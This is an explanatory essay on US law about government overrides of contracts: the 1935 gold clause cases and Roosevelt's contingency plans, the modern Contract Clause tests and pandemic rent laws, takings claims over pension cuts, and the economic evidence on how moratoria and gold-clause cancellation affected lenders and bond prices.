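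The reasoning has a gap even on its own terms. In *Norman*, Hughes had read the gold clause as a promise of money, with gold only as the measure. Perry could have received $16,931.25 in paper without holding or exporting any gold, and no rule about gold coin would have prevented him from spending it. The controls that kept him from having the coins therefore do not explain why he could not have their value. Vladeck makes the same objection in *178. The Gold Clause Cases* and says the reasoning is widely considered unpersuasive. He quotes Henry Hart, who wrote in the *Harvard Law Review* a few months after the ruling that "few more baffling pronouncements" had ever come from the Court.

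The parties to Perry's bond had chosen gold as the measure of value, and the bond did not mention prices. Hughes later replaced gold with prices. His best defense is that he had read the clause as insurance against a fall in the value of the currency. Judged by prices, no such fall had occurred, since a dollar still bought more in 1934 than it had in 1926.

### The gold certificates

Hughes applied a similar argument to paper money in *Nortz v. United States*, decided the same day. Nortz held $106,300 in gold certificates, notes that the Treasury had promised to redeem in gold coin. On January 17, 1934, the last day for handing them in, he surrendered them under protest and received $106,300 in ordinary currency. He claimed another $64,334.07, based on a gold price of $33.43 an ounce, as compensation for property the government had taken.

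Hughes assumed that Nortz had been entitled to the coin but reasoned that he had lost nothing, because he would have had to hand it straight back for the same number of paper dollars. Nortz could not easily dispute this, since he had conceded that Congress could compel everyone to surrender their gold. He had also demanded the coin two weeks before Roosevelt devalued the dollar, which weakened his claim. Perry's claim was stronger on both points, because he presented his bond after the devaluation and its clause set a standard of value that the government could have met in paper.

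### Stone and the dissenters

Justice Harlan Stone supplied the fifth vote against Perry but did not join Hughes's opinion. He said the government had repudiated its promise by refusing to pay, and that he deplored the refusal. But he thought Congress had used its power over money to make the government immune from liability, just as it had released the railroads in *Norman*. He saw no point in telling Perry, "to whom we deny any remedy", that his right was inviolable.

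Stone also thought the declaration could do harm. Hughes had found no loss because the government strictly controlled gold. If Congress later stabilized the dollar by resuming gold payments with less gold per dollar and reopening a free gold market, that reasoning would no longer hold, and bondholders might be able to prove damages. The ruling therefore gave the government a financial reason to keep the controls.

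McReynolds and the other dissenters agreed with Hughes that the promise was binding, and concluded that the government had to pay. He objected that if the Court declared the obligation valid but found no damage, the government could take back what it had promised, which made default "both easy and safe". He compared the government to a debtor who hides assets from creditors, which any court would treat as fraud. On May 2, 1933, five weeks before Congress cancelled the promise, the Treasury issued more than $550 million of notes promising gold coin, although it had already withdrawn the coin from circulation.

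McReynolds's best evidence that a court could measure the loss was a credit that Congress authorized for the Philippine government in June 1934. That government kept its currency reserves in American banks, and the credit of $23,862,750.78 equaled the increase in the gold value of those deposits caused by the devaluation, less interest. Perry had calculated his claim in essentially the same way. The credit shows that the calculation was easy, but it does not prove that Congress owed Perry the same, because Congress was free to be generous to a government that depended on it.

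### What the administration had prepared

Roosevelt did not know that he would win. On the evening of January 10, 1935, during the week of the oral arguments, he met Treasury officials at the White House, including Robert Jackson, a government lawyer and later a Supreme Court justice. According to The Jackson List's *White House Discussion of the Possibility of Losing in the Supreme Court* (2025), Jackson recalled Roosevelt saying he could not accept an adverse decision. The group discussed adding justices to the Court, and Jackson wrote that outright defiance was possible, but he did not record who raised it or how seriously. Whittington reports that the attorney general privately advised Roosevelt to enlarge the Court at once and demand a rehearing.

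Roosevelt also had a more ingenious idea, which the historian Eric Rauchway describes in *Compelled to look beyond* (2024). Federal Reserve branches would honor the promise to pay gold at the teller's window but forbid anyone to take it out of the building, so customers who wanted money to spend would have to change the gold back into paper. Hughes's damages argument had much the same effect, since it treated gold that a creditor could not use as worth no more than paper.

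Roosevelt also prepared a speech in case the Court ordered him to reverse course. He would have said that the justices had followed the letter of the law as they saw it, but that obeying them would endanger the country so much that he was "compelled to look beyond the letter of the law to the spirit". He planned to announce further measures in the following days.

The legal scholar William Baude argues in *Jurisdiction and Constitutional Crisis* (2013) that the core of Roosevelt's plan for losing the government bond case was lawful. A judgment for Perry would have settled only his own $10,000 claim. Other bondholders would have had to sue separately, and the government intended to invoke its immunity against them. In the meantime, Roosevelt apparently planned to suspend payment on the bonds for 90 days, and Baude finds no obvious legal basis for that. The plan would not have helped with private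 debts, because a railroad has no immunity. If Norman had won, Roosevelt would have needed Congress to enlarge the Court or take away its power to hear such appeals.

Scholars disagree about whether this pressure affected the outcome. Vladeck thinks the justices may have heard of the planning, but also suggests the majority simply shared the administration's fear of economic ruin. *Fool's Gold* (Long, 2025) argues that the Court did not back down before a strong president, and that *Perry* was a compromise Hughes devised between two opposing factions. If it was a compromise, it won over neither Stone nor the dissenters, and only three other justices joined it. The same five justices had also upheld Minnesota's moratorium a year earlier, without any known threat of defiance, so their votes against Perry need no special explanation, though Hughes's odd reasoning about damages is harder to explain.

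### How Congress closed the courts

Hughes had said only that Perry had not shown a loss, so another bondholder might still prove one, especially if prices rose. On June 27, 1935, in his *Message to Congress on Gold Clauses in Government Bonds*, Roosevelt asked Congress to withdraw the government's consent to such suits. He called that consent "an act of grace", quoted Hughes's phrase about unjustified enrichment, and said that bonds with gold clauses had traded no higher than bonds without them. If so, investors already considered the clause worthless. But Roosevelt also told Congress that the possibility of lawsuits encouraged speculation, so he evidently thought a claim had some chance of succeeding.

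Congress agreed, and on August 27 it passed the resolution *Authorizing exchange of coins and currencies and immediate payment of gold-clause securities* (1935). Bondholders could cash in their bonds early, at face value with interest, until January 1, 1936, or a slightly later date if the Treasury chose. They had until January 1, 1936 to sue for more than the face amount. Except for claims that could still go to court, the resolution also barred the Treasury from paying these bonds other than dollar for dollar, so officials could not voluntarily honor the gold clause even if they thought the government should.

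Some bondholders tried a narrower claim. Smyth owned a $10,000 Liberty bond due in 1947 that paid 3½ percent interest. The Treasury called it for redemption in June 1935, and under the bond's terms interest stopped on the redemption date. In December Smyth demanded gold, and the Treasury refused. He then demanded the latest six months' interest, $175. He argued that the call was invalid because the Treasury never intended to pay what the bond promised, so interest was still running. Since he asked for the interest in ordinary dollars, the new limit on suits did not bar his claim. Another owner sued over a coupon worth $1.07.

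In *Smyth v. United States* (1937), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled against the bondholders by six votes to three. Justice Cardozo wrote that a call only moved the due date forward and did not promise payment in any particular kind of money. Interest ended on that date, whatever else the bondholders were entitled to then. He declined to say whether *Perry* was right. Justice Stone, concurring separately, now said outright that the Joint Resolution was valid for government bonds too. He argued that the government's power to borrow could hardly limit its power over money, since the borrowing power could never be used to force the government to pay. The dissenters answered that the bond allowed early redemption only at face value, and that the Treasury was offering paper money worth 59 percent of it.

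The 1935 limit also covers claims by people who had to surrender gold. In *Laycock v. United States*, a federal appeals court relied on it without deciding whether the government had taken the claimant's property, so a promisee can lose before a judge considers the Fifth Amendment. *Perry*'s principle has had more practical value for some other government contracts, because later courts have awarded damages for breaking them, even when a new statute caused the breach. The U.S. Code still withdraws consent to suits for more than the face amount of gold-clause bonds, but holders may sue for the face amount itself, which Congress never tried to cancel.

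## The tests courts apply today, including in the pandemic

Chief Justice Hughes gave five grounds for upholding Minnesota's mortgage moratorium. When a state overrides existing contracts today, courts still look for a public purpose and reasonable terms, but they no longer require an emergency or a time limit. Their test for federal laws that override contracts is even more lenient.

### The test for state laws

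A court must first confirm that the Contract Clause applies. According to Justia's *Obligation of Contracts*, the clause covers acts of a state legislature, city ordinances, and agency regulations with the force of a statute. The contract must also be older than the law. In the Sixth Circuit's *Lathfield Investments, LLC v. City of Lathrup Village* (2025), a Michigan landlord had promised to keep its tenants' names confidential, but the city required landlords to file a list of tenants. The federal appeals court noted that the city had adopted its rule in 1999, long before the landlord bought the property. The rule therefore could not have impaired the landlord's later leases.

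If the clause applies, the court works through three steps:

1. It decides whether the law substantially impairs the contract. It considers how much the law undermines the bargain, how far it upsets a party's reasonable expectations, and whether that party can easily protect the right or get it back. If the impairment is not substantial, the law stands.
2. It asks whether the state had "a significant and legitimate public purpose", such as dealing with a broad social or economic problem. A wish to benefit a favored few is not enough.
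3. It asks whether the law pursues that purpose on reasonable conditions and by appropriate means. If the contract is between private parties, the court usually defers to the legislature's judgment. It defers less if the state is getting out of its own debt.

The Sixth Circuit puts the burden on the challenger at every step, so a creditor has to show that the law's conditions are unreasonable. In *Sveen v. Melin* (2018), the Supreme Court combined the second and third steps and called the procedure a two-step test.

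### How the Court built the test

New York and New Jersey jointly run the Port Authority, which sells bonds and repays them from tolls and other income. In 1962 the two states promised its bondholders that the authority would limit how much of this income it spent on passenger railroads, which were losing money. In 1974 they repealed the promise, for old bonds as well as new ones, because they wanted to raise tolls on drivers and spend the money on public transport.

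In *United States Trust Co. v. New Jersey* (1977), the U.S. Supreme Court struck down the repeal by four votes to three. Justice Harry Blackmun wrote that a court should not simply accept a state's claim that it must break its own promise, because governments can always find a use for extra money. The states could have discouraged driving in other ways, such as taxing gasoline or parking. They also knew that public transport was needed when they made the promise.

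The Port Authority was still paying its bondholders in full, so they had lost a safeguard but no money. Perry's suit over a government gold bond had failed because he could not prove a loss. The Port Authority's bondholders did not need to prove one because they asked the Court to strike down the repeal, not to award damages.

Blackmun also said that the remaining *Blaisdell* factors, an emergency and a time limit, help to show that a law is reasonable, but that a state does not need them in every case. *Hahn* had already made the time limit easy to extend.

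A year later, in *Allied Structural Steel Co. v. Spannaus* (1978), the Court applied the clause to a private contract. The case, excerpted in Oregon State University's *The Contracts Clause*, concerned an Illinois company with 30 employees in a Minnesota office. Under its pension plan, the company could stop contributing at any time and owe its workers nothing beyond the money already in the fund. In 1974 Minnesota required certain employers that closed an office in the state to finance pensions for everyone who had worked for them for ten years, including workers not entitled to a pension under the plan. When Allied began to close its office, the state charged it about $185,000.

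The Court struck down this law by five votes to three. Justice Potter Stewart wrote that a more severe impairment needs a stronger justification. Allied had for years based its contributions on the plan's terms, which the law changed suddenly and retroactively. The law also applied to only a few employers, and Minnesota had not passed it to meet an emergency. A state no longer needs an emergency to justify impairing contracts, but the lack of one can still count against it.

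In *Energy Reserves Group v. Kansas Power & Light Co.* (1983), the Supreme Court set out the three steps in their present form and unanimously upheld a Kansas law. A gas producer had signed contracts in 1975 that let it raise its price whenever the government set a higher one. Congress then allowed much higher gas prices, and Kansas barred producers from using the new federal prices to trigger such clauses. The Court found no substantial impairment, because the state had long regulated the gas business and the contracts themselves were subject to future laws. A company in a heavily regulated industry can therefore expect less protection at the first step. The Court added that the law would also have passed the other steps, since Kansas could reasonably protect customers from sudden price increases.

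### *Sveen v. Melin*

Mark Sveen bought life insurance in 1998 and named his wife, Kaye Melin, as the beneficiary, with his two children next in line. In 2002 Minnesota passed a law under which a divorce automatically cancels a spouse's designation as beneficiary. The couple divorced in 2007, and Sveen died in 2011 without changing the policy. His children claimed the money under the 2002 law, and Melin argued that the state could not rewrite a contract from 1998.

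The Supreme Court ruled 8–1 for the children. Justice Elena Kagan, writing for the majority, stopped at the first step because she found no substantial impairment. She gave three reasons. Most people do not want a former spouse to collect their life insurance, so the law usually carries out what the policyholder intended. Nobody could count on a choice of beneficiary surviving a divorce, because divorce courts had always been able to change it. Sveen could also have made Melin the beneficiary again at any time by sending the insurer a form.

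Kagan compared the form to other small tasks that the Court had let states impose on people with existing contracts. In *Gilfillan v. Union Canal Co.* (1883), a canal company offered its bondholders a settlement that reduced their interest. A state law treated bondholders as having accepted unless they refused in writing. The Court upheld the law because a bondholder who wanted to keep the old terms only had to say so. An override is therefore more likely to survive if the promisee can easily opt out of it.

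Justice Neil Gorsuch, the only dissenter, thought Kagan's reasons conflicted. Minnesota justified the law by assuming that divorced people forget about their insurance, but the Court expected the same people to notice the law and undo its effect. He added that the choice of who gets paid is the most important term of a life insurance policy, so changing it must be a substantial impairment. Melin had testified that she and Sveen agreed to keep each other on their policies after the divorce and had paid the premiums from a joint account. Gorsuch also argued that Minnesota could have achieved its aim less intrusively, for example by having divorce courts remind couples to check their policies.

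Gorsuch argues persuasively that only Sveen could send in the form and that Melin had no way to protect herself after he died. Kagan answers that the contract let Sveen remove Melin at any time while he was alive, so she never had a firm right to the money. *Sveen* is therefore a weak guide to cases in which a promisor owes something definite and cannot withdraw it.

Gorsuch also questioned the test, because the Constitution forbids "any" law that impairs the obligation of contracts, not only laws that impair it substantially and without a good reason. He worried that a judge who weighs a contract against a law's benefits may be influenced by how popular the parties are. But his position was less strict than Sutherland's in *Blaisdell*. Gorsuch would let states make reasonable changes to remedies, and he suggested that they might even alter a contract if they compensated the parties in full.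 Sutherland had thought that no payment could make up for losing what a party had bargained for.

Kagan, writing for the majority, said the case gave the Court no reason to reconsider the test, because courts had upheld laws like Minnesota's since the early 1800s. She did not defend the test against this criticism.

### Three pandemic laws

In spring 2020, governments ordered many businesses to close, and millions of people could not pay their rent. Unemployment in New York rose to 20.3 percent by June, according to the Second Circuit's opinion in *Melendez v. City of New York* (2021). Nobody could seriously doubt the emergency or the states' legitimate purpose, so landlords mostly fought over the third step of the test.

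Los Angeles barred landlords from evicting tenants who could not pay because of the pandemic. The tenants still owed the rent, but they had until twelve months after the local emergency ended to pay it, without interest or late fees. In *Apartment Association of Los Angeles County v. City of Los Angeles* (2021), a landlords' group asked the federal courts to block the ordinance.

A shop or restaurant often rents its premises through a company with few assets, so the landlord has the owner promise to pay if the company does not. A New York City law made these promises, called personal guaranties, permanently unenforceable for rent that certain businesses affected by the shutdown orders owed for the period from March 7, 2020 to June 30, 2021. If the rent was $10,000 a month, due on the first, the landlord could never collect 15 payments, or $150,000, from the owner. The company still owed the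 money, but if it had gone out of business, the landlord would probably get nothing.

Minnesota's governor issued orders that stopped landlords from evicting tenants or refusing to renew their leases, with a few exceptions, such as tenants who endangered others. In *Heights Apartments v. Walz* (2022), a landlord argued that the orders protected many tenants who did not need help.

| | Los Angeles | New York City | Minnesota |
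|---|---|---|---|
| What the landlord lost | The power to evict for unpaid rent, and prompt payment | The owner's promise to pay if the business did not | The power to evict most tenants, or to end a lease when it ran out |
| Did the debt survive? | Yes | Only against the business | Yes |
| Compensation | None | None | None |
| Relief limited to people in need? | Yes, nonpayment had to result from the pandemic | No, the owner could be rich | No |
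| Result | The Ninth Circuit refused to block the ordinance (2021) | The Second Circuit revived the lawsuit (2021), and a trial judge found the law unconstitutional (2023) | The Eighth Circuit revived the lawsuit (2022) |

The landlords in these cases had to meet different standards. The Los Angeles group wanted an order blocking the ordinance before trial, so it had to show that it would probably win. In the other two cases, trial judges had dismissed the lawsuits, and the landlords only had to show that their claims were plausible. This may explain some of the difference in results. In New York, Judge Ronnie Abrams dismissed the landlords' claim in 2020 but ruled in their favor on reconsideration in 2023. The 2023 ruling is the strongest evidence against any of the three laws, because she had the full record by then.

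### Why cancelling guaranties fared worse than delaying rent

The Los Angeles landlords argued from *Blaisdell* that a state must make tenants pay a reasonable rent during the delay. The Ninth Circuit rejected this argument. It noted that the Supreme Court had since moved away from treating the conditions in *Blaisdell* as requirements, and it deferred to the city's view of what the crisis called for. This was a significant loss for creditors, because the Blaisdells had paid $40 a month and the Supreme Court in *Kavanaugh* had struck down a long delay without interim payments. If a tenant paid $2,000 of rent two and a half years late without interest, the payment would be worth only about $1,730 to the landlord, discounted at 6 percent a year.

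Under the ordinance, the landlord could still claim the whole $2,000. The city explained that it delayed payment because tenants could not work during the shutdown but would be able to pay once they returned to work. New York's cancellation is harder to explain this way. A restaurant owner who could not pay in May 2020 might have been able to pay in 2022, when the restaurant was full again, but the landlord would still have had no claim against the owner.

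The Second Circuit majority had further doubts about whether the city's law was reasonable. The city wanted to help small businesses survive, but the law protected people who had guaranteed the rent whether or not the business ever reopened, and they did not have to show that they were short of money. Landlords bore the whole cost, and the city gave them nothing in return. Judge Susan Carney dissented from the decision to revive the claim.

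The scale of public spending also strengthened the landlords' case. Between March 2020 and March 2021 Congress appropriated about $5 trillion for pandemic relief. Small businesses could spend some of this money on rent, including part of a $349 billion loan program and a $28.6 billion fund for restaurants. In 2021 New York State offered small businesses grants of $5,000 to $50,000, which they could also spend on rent. Governments could therefore help tenants at the taxpayers' expense, as Brandeis had recommended in *Radford*, without cancelling anyone's guaranty. The city could reply that it could not raise trillions of dollars and that the federal money had not reached every business in time. That might have justified suspending the guaranties until the aid arrived, but not cancelling them.

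The Minnesota case shows that a delay can also fail if it is too broad. The tenants still owed their rent, but the governor's orders protected tenants whom the pandemic had not harmed and tenants who had broken lease terms unrelated to money. The Eighth Circuit did not see how this served the purpose of the orders, and it let the landlord's Contract Clause and takings claims go forward. Even if it pays the creditor nothing, a state has a good chance under the current test if it limits relief to people in need and preserves the debt, neither of which New York's law did.

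The difference between delay and cancellation is smaller in practice than in law. A tenant who owes a year's rent may move away or go bankrupt before it comes due, and a landlord who could not evict that tenant has also lost the chance to rent to someone else. The Contract Clause does not protect landlords well against these losses, because courts look mainly at what the creditor is still entitled to, not how much the creditor eventually collects.

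### Who may sue

A creditor whose state has overridden a contract also needs a legal basis to sue. The New York landlords used Section 1983, a federal civil rights statute that lets people sue cities and state or local officials for violating rights that the Constitution secures. The Sixth Circuit does not allow Section 1983 suits under the Contract Clause. It relies on *Carter v. Greenhow* (1885), in which the Supreme Court said that the clause gives individuals rights only "indirectly and incidentally". The Michigan landlord would therefore have lost even if its leases had been older than the city's rule.

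Pacific Legal Foundation's *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*, filed for a landlord in September 2025, asked the Supreme Court to settle the question. According to the petition, the Fourth and Sixth Circuits, which cover nine states, bar such suits. The Ninth Circuit expressly allows them, and the Second, Third and Eighth have decided cases assuming they are proper. The petition argued that the Court had already read *Carter* narrowly in 1991, when it let people use Section 1983 to enforce the Constitution's limits on state interference with interstate commerce. If a limit on state power over commerce creates an individual right, it is hard to see why a limit on state power over contracts does not. The Pacific Legal Foundation reports that the Court declined to take the case, so the answer still depends on where the creditor sues.

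Creditors in those nine states still have some protection despite the split, because the clause often comes up in lawsuits between private parties. The Home Building & Loan Association relied on it when the Blaisdells asked for more time, and Melin relied on it when Sveen's children claimed the insurance money. A promisee who can sue the promisor can therefore argue that the law excusing the promisor is invalid. The split matters more to someone who wants to sue the government directly, for instance to stop a law before it takes effect.

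### Whether the test will last

The Supreme Court has not used the Contract Clause to strike down a state law since *Allied* in 1978. In 2025 the property law blog inversecondemnation announced *Is There Life in the Ruins?*, an article by the historian James Ely on the cases since *Sveen*. The pandemic rulings suggest that the clause still has some force, at least in the lower courts.

Brahin (2024), in *Contract Rights after Lochner*, argues that the Court should gradually bring the Contract Clause closer to its original meaning by using the tiers of scrutiny, the levels of strictness that courts apply to other constitutional rights. At the lowest level a law needs only a rational basis, and at the highest it must be the least harmful way to achieve a compelling aim. Brahin prefers this to overturning almost a century of decisions at once.

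A stricter tier would help creditors most at the third step, where courts now tend to defer to the legislature. It would not fully answer Gorsuch's objection, because judges would still have to weigh a state's reasons for impairing a contract, and the clause does not mention such reasons. It is also unclear how many justices want a change. Clarence Thomas and Samuel Alito, who might have been expected to sympathize with Gorsuch, joined Kagan's opinion in 2018. But that opinion left the question open, so their votes are little evidence of what they would do in a case with a more serious impairment.

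### The tests for federal laws

Courts apply the rational-basis test of *Pension Benefit Guaranty Corp. v. R.A. Gray & Co.* (1984) to acts of Congress instead of these three steps, and challengers almost never win. Congress needs a rational purpose for making a law retroactive, in addition to a rational purpose for the law itself. Retroactivity had a rational purpose in *Gray*, because employers might otherwise have rushed to leave their shared pension plans while Congress was still debating the bill.

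*Eastern Enterprises v. Apfel* (1998) is the main exception, though its scope is unclear. Eastern had mined coal until 1965, when it transferred its mines to a subsidiary. In 1992 Congress made Eastern pay for the health care of more than 1,000 retired miners who had worked for it decades earlier, which could have cost $50 million to $100 million in total. Five justices ruled for Eastern, but for different reasons. Four said that Congress had taken its property, because the burden was severe, retroactive, and out of proportion to anything Eastern had promised. Justice Anthony Kennedy thought the law was so retroactive that it violated due process, but he did not consider it a taking because it did not affect any particular piece of property. The four dissenters agreed that it was not a taking.

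So a majority found the law invalid, and a different majority thought the Takings Clause did not apply. Lower courts have mostly limited the decision to similar facts. The case also differs considerably from an override of a contract, because Congress created a new debt for Eastern rather than releasing anyone from an old promise. Someone who loses a promised payment can cite the decision to argue that a very severe and surprising loss is unconstitutional, but would have trouble saying which part of the Constitution forbids it.

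### Pension rights and the Takings Clause

A recent case tested how much the Takings Clause protects people who hold only a promise of money. Federal law had long barred pension plans from cutting benefits that workers had earned. Plans shared by several employers could cut them only once they could no longer pay the benefits due that year. Until then, a plan running out of money had to keep paying its current retirees in full, which left less for younger workers. In 2014 Congress let these shared plans cut benefits earlier, if they expected to run out of money within about fourteen years.

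The act required the Treasury to approve the cuts, which could not be much larger than the plan needed to survive. A plan could not cut the pensions of people who were disabled or over 80, and it had to leave everyone else at least 110 percent of the amount a federal insurance agency guaranteed. Members could vote on the cuts, but the act counted anyone who did not vote as a supporter, and in some cases the Treasury could let the cuts go ahead even if members voted against them.

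A Teamsters plan in New York State used the act to cut retirees' pensions by 29 percent, and retirees sued the United States for compensation. Each named plaintiff lost more than $1,000 a month, according to the retirees' question to the Supreme Court, which is reproduced in Fed Circuit Blog's *King v. United States*.

In *King v. US* (2025), the Federal Circuit assumed, without deciding, that the retirees' right to their full pensions was property under the Fifth Amendment, which left the question of whether the government had taken it. The government must pay when it takes over specific property, whatever its reasons, but when it only regulates property, courts weigh the owner's loss against other factors and usually rule against the owner.

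The retirees argued for the stricter rule, saying that the government had let the plan take money promised to them and use it for other members. The Federal Circuit answered that they did not own any of the money in the plan. The court compared them to unsecured creditors, who have a claim against a debtor but no right to any particular asset. It distinguished *Radford* because the bank in that case had a mortgage on a specific farm. It also relied on *Norman* and on a 1986 Supreme Court decision that repeated Hughes's remark about the "congenital infirmity" of contracts on subjects that Congress controls.

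The retirees lost under the more flexible test as well. The trial court had found that a 29 percent loss was not large enough. By comparison, Norman had lost about 41 percent of the gold value of his coupon. The court had also found that the retirees could not have been certain of full payment. The plan's documents warned that if the plan ended, members would receive only as much as it could afford.

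This result is discouraging for promisees who have already kept their side of a bargain. An appeals court had suggested, in the case about American workers in Libya, that people who lose pay for work they have already done would have a better takings claim. The retirees had earned their pensions over many years of work, but they still lost. The government had a stronger justification here, because the plan was running out of money and the cuts were meant to keep it going for everyone.

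Most of the retirees got their money back from Congress, which chose to pay without a court order. In 2021 it gave struggling plans enough money to restore the old benefits and repay the earlier cuts. The court put this plan's share at more than $963 million, while the Department of Justice's *Brief for the United States in Opposition* (2026) gives a figure of more than $1.3 billion. Congress did not pay interest, and it paid nothing for retirees who had died in the meantime. Someone who lost $1,000 a month for five years would have received $60,000, but not the roughly $9,800 it could have earned at 6 percent.

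The retirees asked the Supreme Court to hear the case, arguing that lower courts were using three different standards. Some courts require the government to pay if it seizes a right to money linked to a specific, identifiable property interest. Others require the money to come from a specific fund. The retirees said the Federal Circuit had gone further by requiring them to own part of the fund itself. Epstein (2026), in *Brief of Prof. Richard A. Epstein and the Manhattan Institute*, supported them and asked the Court to consider whether a contractual right is property under the Takings Clause. The Department of Justice denied that the courts disagreed. It also argued that the retirees had no property right in their full pensions, a point the appeals court had not needed to decide.

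On June 1, 2026, the Supreme Court declined to hear the case, as the legal news service Mealey's reported in *U.S. Supreme Court Won't Review Federal Circuit Takings Ruling In Pension Case*. Its refusal sets no precedent, and other courts may keep their more generous standards. But people who want more than $10,000 from the United States for a taking generally have to sue in the Court of Federal Claims, and appeals from that court go to the Federal Circuit. The ruling in *King* therefore governs the claims of most people who lose a promised payment because of an act of Congress.

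## What the overrides did to creditors and to later lending

Critics of Minnesota's moratorium argued that it would scare lenders away, and economists have since looked for evidence that such laws did. Farm credit probably became somewhat scarcer and more expensive in states with moratoria, but the federal government went on borrowing easily after it cancelled its gold clauses. Holders of company bonds may even have gained, on average, from the cancellation of the gold clauses in their bonds.

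### Farm loans after the moratoria

*Changing the Rules* (Wheelock, 2008) lists 27 states with moratoria, including Oregon and Arkansas. Other counts leave out Oregon, whose legislature acted only by joint resolution, and some also leave out Arkansas.

Wheelock also reviews the older research, which compared farming in states with and without relief laws. Rucker and Alston found in 1987 that the laws reduced farm failures. Alston had found in 1984 that private lenders made significantly fewer farm loans in states with moratoria and tended to charge higher interest. In 1990 Rucker added that banks and individuals cut their lending more than insurance companies. Insurers had safer borrowers and had generally been more willing to grant extensions, so a moratorium cost them less. Wheelock doesn't give the size of these effects, and he knew of no research on whether the laws reduced foreclosures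 on homes like the Blaisdells'.

A simple comparison of states with and without moratoria can mislead, because the states that adopted them were in worse trouble. Alston found that a high farm foreclosure rate was the strongest predictor of adoption, and lenders had reason to be wary of states with many foreclosures even without a moratorium. Some of the states that didn't adopt one were also risky for lenders. Missouri and Indiana had many farm foreclosures but little demand for a moratorium, because their ordinary laws already favored borrowers.

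Drall and Rawcliffe (2026), in *The Economic Consequences of Foreclosure Suspensions in the Great Depression*, tried to get around this problem with census data on about 3,000 counties. A moratorium should matter most where many farms have mortgages, so they measured whether the gap between heavily and lightly mortgaged counties grew more after 1930 in the 25 states they counted as having moratoria. They also compared neighboring counties on opposite sides of a state line where only one state had a moratorium.

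Researchers found that in the most heavily mortgaged quarter of counties, moratoria left about 15 percent more farms, or around 300 more in a typical county, and the difference lasted until at least 1960. But farmers in these counties were no more likely to still own a farm in 1940, so some lenders may have ended up with land that someone else kept farming.

The evidence on interest rates is weaker. Drall and Rawcliffe estimate that moratoria raised farm mortgage rates by about 0.3 of a percentage point by 1940 in heavily mortgaged counties near state borders, or about $15 a year on a $5,000 mortgage. Their abstract gives a larger effect of roughly 10 percent, which is about 0.65 of a point at the average rate of 6.5 percent. They found no effect when they used all counties instead of only those near borders.

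Part of the border result may also be unrelated to the moratoria. In 1930, farmers on the moratorium side of the border paid interest rates about 3 percent lower than their neighbors did, a gap of 0.2 percentage points. Rates across the country converged over the next decade. If that gap closed too, it would account for about two-thirds of the 0.3-point rise.

### Distrust or riskier borrowers

Even if moratoria did raise interest rates, lenders may not have lost trust in the law. Drall and Rawcliffe consider three explanations. They reject the first, that moratoria weakened local banks, because banks failed at similar rates in both groups of states. The second is that lenders charged more because they feared another moratorium. The third is that the surviving farms were riskier borrowers because they were smaller, had less machinery and suffered more crop failures. Lenders would charge such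 farms more even if they were certain that no legislature would intervene again. The data do not separate the second and third explanations.

Lenders may also have expected relief laws and charged for the risk before 1933. A moratorium would then have been little surprise, and rates would hardly have moved afterwards. Rates in 1930 do not show such a premium, since they were about 5 percent lower in the states that later adopted moratoria. But those states also had more banks, and competition may have hidden a small premium. Lenders also had some legal grounds to expect that relief laws would not stand, because the US Supreme Court had struck down such laws after earlier panics.

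*Blaisdell* removed that reassurance in every state at once. From January 1934, a lender in Missouri knew that Missouri could pass a moratorium too. If lenders across the country raised their rates in response, a comparison between states would not show it. Federal lending makes the effect even harder to detect. By March 1940, two federal programs had nearly $2.7 billion of farm mortgages outstanding, some at a rate Congress had fixed at 4 percent, so farmers depended less on private lenders.

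Lenders also had reasons not to react strongly. Fewer than 5 percent of eligible Minnesota borrowers applied to a court, according to a 1934 article that Drall and Rawcliffe cite, and most worked out terms with the lender instead. Judges also turned away hopeless cases. The Minnesota Supreme Court refused to give Mary Bukowski, a widow, another year to redeem her 200-acre farm. She had paid nothing on her $6,500 mortgage for five years and owed more than $1,300 in taxes. In 1938 the highest courts of Nebraska and Mississippi ruled that the emergency was over and ended their states' moratoriums, as courts were supposed to under *Blaisdell*.

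### How creditors can gain by losing a right

A lender whose borrower stops paying usually wants to foreclose before the property loses more value. If every lender in a county does this in the same year, the auctions push prices down, and other borrowers then owe more than their homes or farms are worth. Wheelock suggests that a moratorium may have benefited lenders as a group by stopping this spiral, even though each wanted to foreclose. Drall and Rawcliffe found no change in the total value of a county's farmland, which offers little support for a lasting gain of this kind. But they relied on farmers' own estimates of what their land was worth in normal conditions, which would not show how far auction prices might have fallen in 1933.

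Gold clauses could hurt creditors in a similar way. Suppose a railroad has issued 100 bonds of $1,000 each, and its assets are worth $150,000. With the gold clause in force after the devaluation, the railroad owes $169,300 and goes bankrupt. If legal fees, delays and lost business use up 40 percent of its assets, each bondholder gets $900. Without the clause, the railroad owes $100,000, stays in business and pays each bondholder $1,000. Each is $100 better off, despite losing the right to another $693.

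They could in theory agree to this. But if 99 of them gave up the clause, the railroad could afford to pay the last one $1,693, so each has a reason to hold out. A law that cancels everyone's clause at once prevents such holdouts.

Creditors benefit from the cancellation only if the debtor is weak. If the railroad's assets were worth $300,000, it could pay the gold value in full, and the cancellation would cost every bondholder $693. A law that covers all debtors, as the Joint Resolution did, helps the creditors of weak companies and hurts the creditors of strong ones.

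### Bond and share prices after the gold ruling

Kroszner (1998), in *Is it Better to Forgive than to Receive?*, tested this argument with prices from February 18, 1935, the day the Supreme Court upheld the resolution. Chicago Booth, the business school where he taught, reports his results in an article, *Is It Better to Forgive than Receive?* Corporate bonds rose by 0.89 percent on average, and bonds of companies with low credit ratings rose more than those of safer companies. Shares rose by 5 percent in companies with debt and by 3.5 percent in companies without any. Government bonds with gold clauses fell.

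One would expect this pattern if the clause had threatened to bankrupt weak companies. Nobody doubted that the government could pay the gold value, so its bondholders lost a possible premium and gained no safety. Shareholders of indebted companies would gain from debt relief in any case, so the rise in share prices is weak evidence of how creditors fared. The bond prices are the important evidence, but they have several limits.

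The change in a bond's price reflects only the net of the two effects. If investors in a $1,000 bond lost $50 of expected gold premium and gained $59 from the lower risk of default, the price rose by $9. A $200 loss and a $209 gain would have raised it by the same amount. The rise therefore shows that the benefit was larger than the loss on average, but not how much creditors gave up.

The change on the day also reflects only the part of the ruling that surprised investors. A news report from early February 1935, in the New Zealand newspaper archive Papers Past, described two weeks of trading driven by guesses about the ruling. If investors had already put the chance of a government win at 75 percent, the 0.89 percent rise would be a quarter of the difference between a government win and a loss, or about 3.6 percent.

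According to Time's *SUPREME COURT*, prices soared on every stock and commodity exchange within ten minutes of the news. Shares in companies without debt rose by 3.5 percent, even though those companies had no gold clauses to escape. Investors were probably also relieved that the country had avoided a monetary crisis, and that relief may have lifted bonds too. Time later reported that the rally in shares soon faded, while government bonds climbed to new records. The first day's fall in government gold bonds is therefore a poor guide to how investors later viewed government debt in general.

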